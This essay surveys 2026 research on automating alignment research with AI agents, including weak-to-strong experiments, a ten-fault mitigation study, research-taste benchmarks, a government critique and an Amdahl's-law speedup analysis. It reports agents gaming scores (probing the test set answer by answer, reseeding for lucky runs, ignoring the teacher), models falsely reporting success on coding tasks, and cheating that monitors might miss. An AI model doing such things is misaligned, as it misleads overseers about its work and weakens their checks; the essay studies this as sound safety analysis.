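In April 2026, Anthropic published a test of how far AI agents could get on an alignment problem with a clear score. The problem is that people may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, using instructions and grades that contain mistakes. In the experiment, a small model stands in for the people. It labels training examples, some of them wrongly, and a larger model trains on those labels. Ideally, the larger model ends up much better than the small one.

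Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, measure success by the performance gap recovered:

PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "teacher" is the small model's accuracy, "student" is the large model's accuracy after learning from the small model, and "ceiling" is the large model's accuracy after training on correct labels. As an invented example, suppose the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 then means the student scores 64.6%, and a PGR of 0.97 means it scores 79.4%.

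The teacher had about half a billion parameters and the student four billion. Their main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days, or 800 hours in total, sharing their findings on a forum, and reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

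The comparison is somewhat unfair to the researchers. They put in about 112 hours in total, if they worked eight-hour days. They were also tuning old methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked and keep whatever happened to score well. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this made their test set more like practice material. Scores on new tasks are therefore better evidence.

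Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method achieved a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The coding score was still twice the human baseline. Their second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

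The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems. It estimates how likely each of the teacher's labels is to be wrong, partly from the student's own judgments, and corrects the labels. The method had scored 0.78 in the small experiment, but on Claude it improved the result by only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect that they extracted the larger model's judgments poorly, and they tried only this one idea. This is only one failure, but it fits the pattern on coding: the agents' methods tended to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents had worked with.

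The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem:

- In mathematics, the most common answer to a question was usually right, so one agent told the student to choose it and ignored the teacher.
- In coding, where the task was to judge whether programs were correct, agents simply ran the programs.
- Some agents trained the same model from many random starting points and kept the luckiest result.
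- Agents changed a single answer, resubmitted the whole set and watched whether the score rose, which revealed the correct answer.

The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Anthropic reports that it detected and disqualified the cheating entries. It could do this because the researchers knew what a real solution would look like. Anthropic also cautions that it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, with one objective measure of success.

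### Ten faults with public tests

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), went beyond a single score. It covered ten faults that already have public tests, including deception, flattery, power seeking and giving in to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals). For each fault, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked for up to 48 hours on a small open model with two to seven billion parameters. Each attempt trained the model for about half an hour.

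For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model's honesty score rises from 40% to 70%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Each fault had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the fractions closed. With two tests, closing 0.9 of one gap and 0.4 of the other gives √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Closing 0.9 of one and none of the other gives zero, so an agent gained nothing by improving the score on only the easiest test.

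To prevent a repeat of the earlier cheating, the researchers hid the test questions from the agents, had a monitor read the agents' code before any training began, and kept one further test for each fault hidden. On the hidden tests, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten faults. The chosen methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The method for deception, for example, still reduced it in a model 4.5 times the size of the original. Petri, an automated audit, also showed improvement for almost every fault. Variety in the tests seems to have mattered, because optimising for a single test did not give a result that generalised.

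A factor of 4.5 is still a small increase. The original model in the deception experiment had about two billion parameters, so the larger one had about nine billion, while the largest openly released models have a trillion or more. The check for side effects was also loose, because it used too few test questions to detect a drop smaller than about 11 to 13 points. Instruction-following got worse for all ten faults, and by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Some of the safety gains may therefore have reduced usefulness more than a commercial developer would accept.

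For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. All of them had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and the agents' best method was picked from roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. In a fairer comparison, some groups of agents started from a human idea, and they did no better than groups that chose their own direction.

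A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and 26 of these involved re-running the same model to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 was the method reported for any fault. The monitor may have missed some, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents did not try very hard to avoid detection. Agents that tried harder might be more difficult to catch.

The last experiment is the closest to what AI companies would need. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, by creating training data for it. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The data that produced this score contained only about 2,400 examples. Sonnet 5 was optimising the same audit that supplied the final score, though, and the early version had already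 received some alignment training. The researchers rejected any data that made the model more aware of being tested, but they did not check whether the gains would last through much further training on other tasks.

All of this requires a test for the fault, and new or rare faults may not have one. Chen and colleagues also expect some harder faults to appear only when a model works on its own for days. Agents can't try hundreds of remedies in a weekend if observing the fault once takes a week.

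### Choosing experiments and judging ideas

Even with unlimited AI labour, a laboratory has a limited number of processors, so it matters which experiments it runs. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) compared how well models and human experts choose experiments. The eight tasks came from AI research and included selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same for every contestant, ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single processor.

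The multiplier is the best expert's computing time divided by the model's computing time to reach the same score. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 2.3, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.37. Its average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

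Models now reach a good result sooner, but the quality of their final result has improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration. Models also seem to depend on a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts, who never tried the hidden version, might have slowed down too. Models were also worse than experts at judging whether an improvement was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1 rarely did.

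A benchmark with a similar name, *TASTE*, covers a task that has no score. Baig, Joren and Benton asked models which of two proposed safety experiments an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, was right 60% of the time, compared with an estimate of about 77% for other researchers. No other model did clearly better than guessing.

That 77% applies only to pairs where a researcher felt strongly. Before any discussion, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, hardly more than chance. A model can't learn expert judgement well from experts who disagree this much. No one ran the proposed experiments to see which were worthwhile, so a model that disagreed with the researchers may sometimes have been right.

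### When nobody notices the error

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, argues that automated alignment research could go badly wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage it. The paper criticises the plan to use each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Before a new model is deployed, someone has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the model is to be secretly pursuing its own aims.

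This assessment relies on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge systematically. For example, someone has to decide how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about the new model. Measuring this directly would mean giving the new model a real chance to do serious harm.

People make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to catch. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human errors. For instance, an agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested. Agents will also produce far more research than people can read carefully, and their arguments may eventually become too difficult for people to follow. Current models already misreport their work at times.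 Given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29%.

Combining the evidence is also difficult, because agents with the same weights and training are likely to make the same mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide some evidence that a model is safe. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the model is equally likely to be safe or scheming before anyone reads the papers. Each paper is sure to be reassuring if the model is safe, and has a 50% chance of being reassuring if it is scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance that all ten are reassuring about a scheming model is 1 in 1,024, so ten reassuring papers reduce the risk that the model is scheming to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten share a false assumption that makes them reassuring whether or not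 the model is safe. The risk is then about 9%, more than ninety times as high.

In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors. The online essay *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* describes a trade-off in alignment between direct and safe feedback. It gives full deployment as one extreme, where researchers would see the real effect of their work. But if the safety assessment was too optimistic, they would find out by releasing a misaligned model.

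### Testing the checkers

Carlsmith replies that people can use the research they are able to check to improve how they check the rest. For example, a company could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then ask physicists from other fields to reach those results with the model's help, using a checking procedure such as a debate between two copies of the model. Because the company knows the right answers, it can see which procedures work, and agents could run a great many such trials. Bowkis and colleagues propose similar experiments, but they and Carlsmith disagree about how far a success would carry over to other questions. A procedure that works for string theory may fail when the question is whether a model is scheming, and philosophy and forecasting have fewer agreed answers to test it on.

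Clymer (2025), in *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do*, argues that people can train an AI to be a good researcher without knowing the answers themselves. They only have to recognise good habits, such as changing one's mind when the evidence changes and pointing out important uncertainties. Developers could test the agents by withholding everything published after 2020 and seeing whether they rediscover the main findings, but this wouldn't reveal errors that people still share. Clymer accepts that the plan fails if the agents are badly misaligned from the start.

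In Clymer's view, AI only has to reach better conclusions than the people who would otherwise do the work. That is a sensible standard for choosing who should do the research, but not enough for deciding whether to release a model, because the best available assessment may still be too poor to rely on.

Another online essay, *AI Safety Isn't So Unique*, argues that safety research isn't drastically different from research in other fields. If so, alignment could borrow solutions from those fields. Carlsmith also expects companies to work hard on evaluating AI research in biology and physics, because it would be profitable. But those solutions might come too late, and a mistake in a safety assessment could do far more harm than a failed laboratory experiment.

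The critique is compatible with Anthropic's results, which concern faults that people can already measure. It gives no estimate of how often undetected errors would occur. Much of the argument counts as conceptual research under Carlsmith's division, so no safe experiment can settle it yet.

### The slow part sets the pace

Suppose a programme of alignment research would take 30 years at the human pace. AI makes a share p of the work k times faster, and the rest continues at the old speed. The overall gain is then

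gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. With k = 50, it gives:

| Share that AI speeds up (p) | Overall gain | Length of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.4 times | 21 years |
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 15 years |
| 0.8 | 4.6 times | 6.5 years |
| 0.95 | 14.5 times | 2 years |

These figures are illustrations. Nobody has measured p or k for alignment, and the 30 years is an assumption too.

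Once k is large, raising it further barely helps. At p = 0.8, infinitely fast agents would shorten the programme from 6.5 years to 6. At p = 0.3, they would save about two months.

But k could easily be much smaller than 50. If people need a fifth of the original time to check each piece of AI work, the fast share can run at most about 4.5 times faster, and at p = 0.8 the programme takes about 11 years. If computing time is the limit, the 2.3 from TasteVal may be a better guide, and the programme takes about 16 years. At the recent rate of doubling, 2.3 would become 50 in little more than a year, but only if the trend continues and holds for alignment.

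### What determines the share

A share of 0.8 would mean that most of the remaining work resembles what Anthropic's agents did, or at least ordinary experiments that people can check quickly. If the share were 0.3, most of the work would be finding the right concepts, judging whether the tests measure the right thing, and putting together the overall assessment.

In the comments on Clymer's essay, one reader suggests that agents able to carry out week-long machine learning tasks, without having any interesting ideas, might speed up safety work five to ten times. Another replies that such tasks would then have to make up more than 90% of the work, because explaining things to the agents and correcting their mistakes also takes time. By the formula, even with infinitely fast agents, the tasks would have to make up at least 80% of the work for a fivefold gain and 90% for a tenfold one. The second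 reader thinks the real work is reaching a deep understanding of intelligence and agency, and that little of this work consists of such tasks. The first thinks ordinary experiments can greatly improve the odds without that understanding. They disagree mainly about what it would take to solve alignment, and measuring the agents' speed more precisely wouldn't settle that.

The share p can also change. If Carlsmith is right, early experiments will make some conceptual questions testable. Suppose this raises p from 0.3 to 0.8 after five years. The first five years then complete about seven years' worth of the programme, and the remaining 23 years' worth takes about five more, for a total of about ten years. But p could fall if more capable models produce work that is harder to check.

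### Could AI find the missing theory?

A theory that predicts how particular training data will change a model's behavior would be a large conceptual advance, but researchers could test it with ordinary experiments, fine-tuning thousands of small models and comparing their behavior with the predictions. Such a theory might also make simulation useful, if solving its equations took less computation than training the model.

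The evidence on whether AI can make such a discovery is thin. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI system classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. The same was true of about 1,600 experiments from the most successful attempts. But the human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Some methods in the April study surprised the researchers, though most were simple and intuitive.

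Learning mechanics, the most developed proposal for such a theory, is about training rather than behaviour. A theory of deception would also need a precise definition of deception, which is still missing, and experiments alone can't establish that a definition captures what people care about. AI may be much better at proving precise statements than at finding the right statement to prove.

Developers would therefore be unwise to set a date for powerful AI on the assumption that the theory will exist by then. They can still search for it, because a candidate theory that makes predictions takes few resources to test.

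### How fast to go

People who want the transition to advanced AI to last decades are relying on a low p. If p is 0.3, agents shorten 30 years of work to 21, and the case for going slowly is almost as strong as it was without them. If p is 0.8, the work takes 6.5 years, so decades are no longer necessary, but this is still consistent with Lifland's estimate of many years of slowdown. People who expect AI to compress the work into a year or two need p to be about 0.95 or higher. Agents would then have to speed up nearly all of the work, including most of the safety assessment that Bowkis and colleagues consider hardest to automate.

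Uncertainty about p is a reason for caution. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.95. A company that plans for two years is as likely to be about 19 years short as it is to be right.

The same agents also speed up capabilities research, which has more clear scores to improve. If p is 0.95 for capabilities and 0.8 for alignment, then during the 6.5 years that alignment needs, capabilities would advance as much as they would have in about 94 years at the old pace. That figure is surely too high, because computing power would run short, but it shows why speeding up alignment research isn't enough by itself. If AI speeds up both kinds of research equally, powerful systems arrive sooner, and alignment research is no further along when they do. It gets further by then only if developers give it more of the AI labour or hold back capabilities. Carlsmith, who thinks there is a real chance of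 automating alignment research safely, still considers restraint on capabilities extremely important.

The formula also implies that a pause is more useful when p is higher. A year's pause yields about 1.4 years of alignment work at the old pace if p is 0.3, and 4.6 years if p is 0.8. Developers might therefore want to save much of their delay until agents can do most of the work that people can check. But by then, the more capable agents may also be better at hiding misconduct, and competitors may be less willing to stop.
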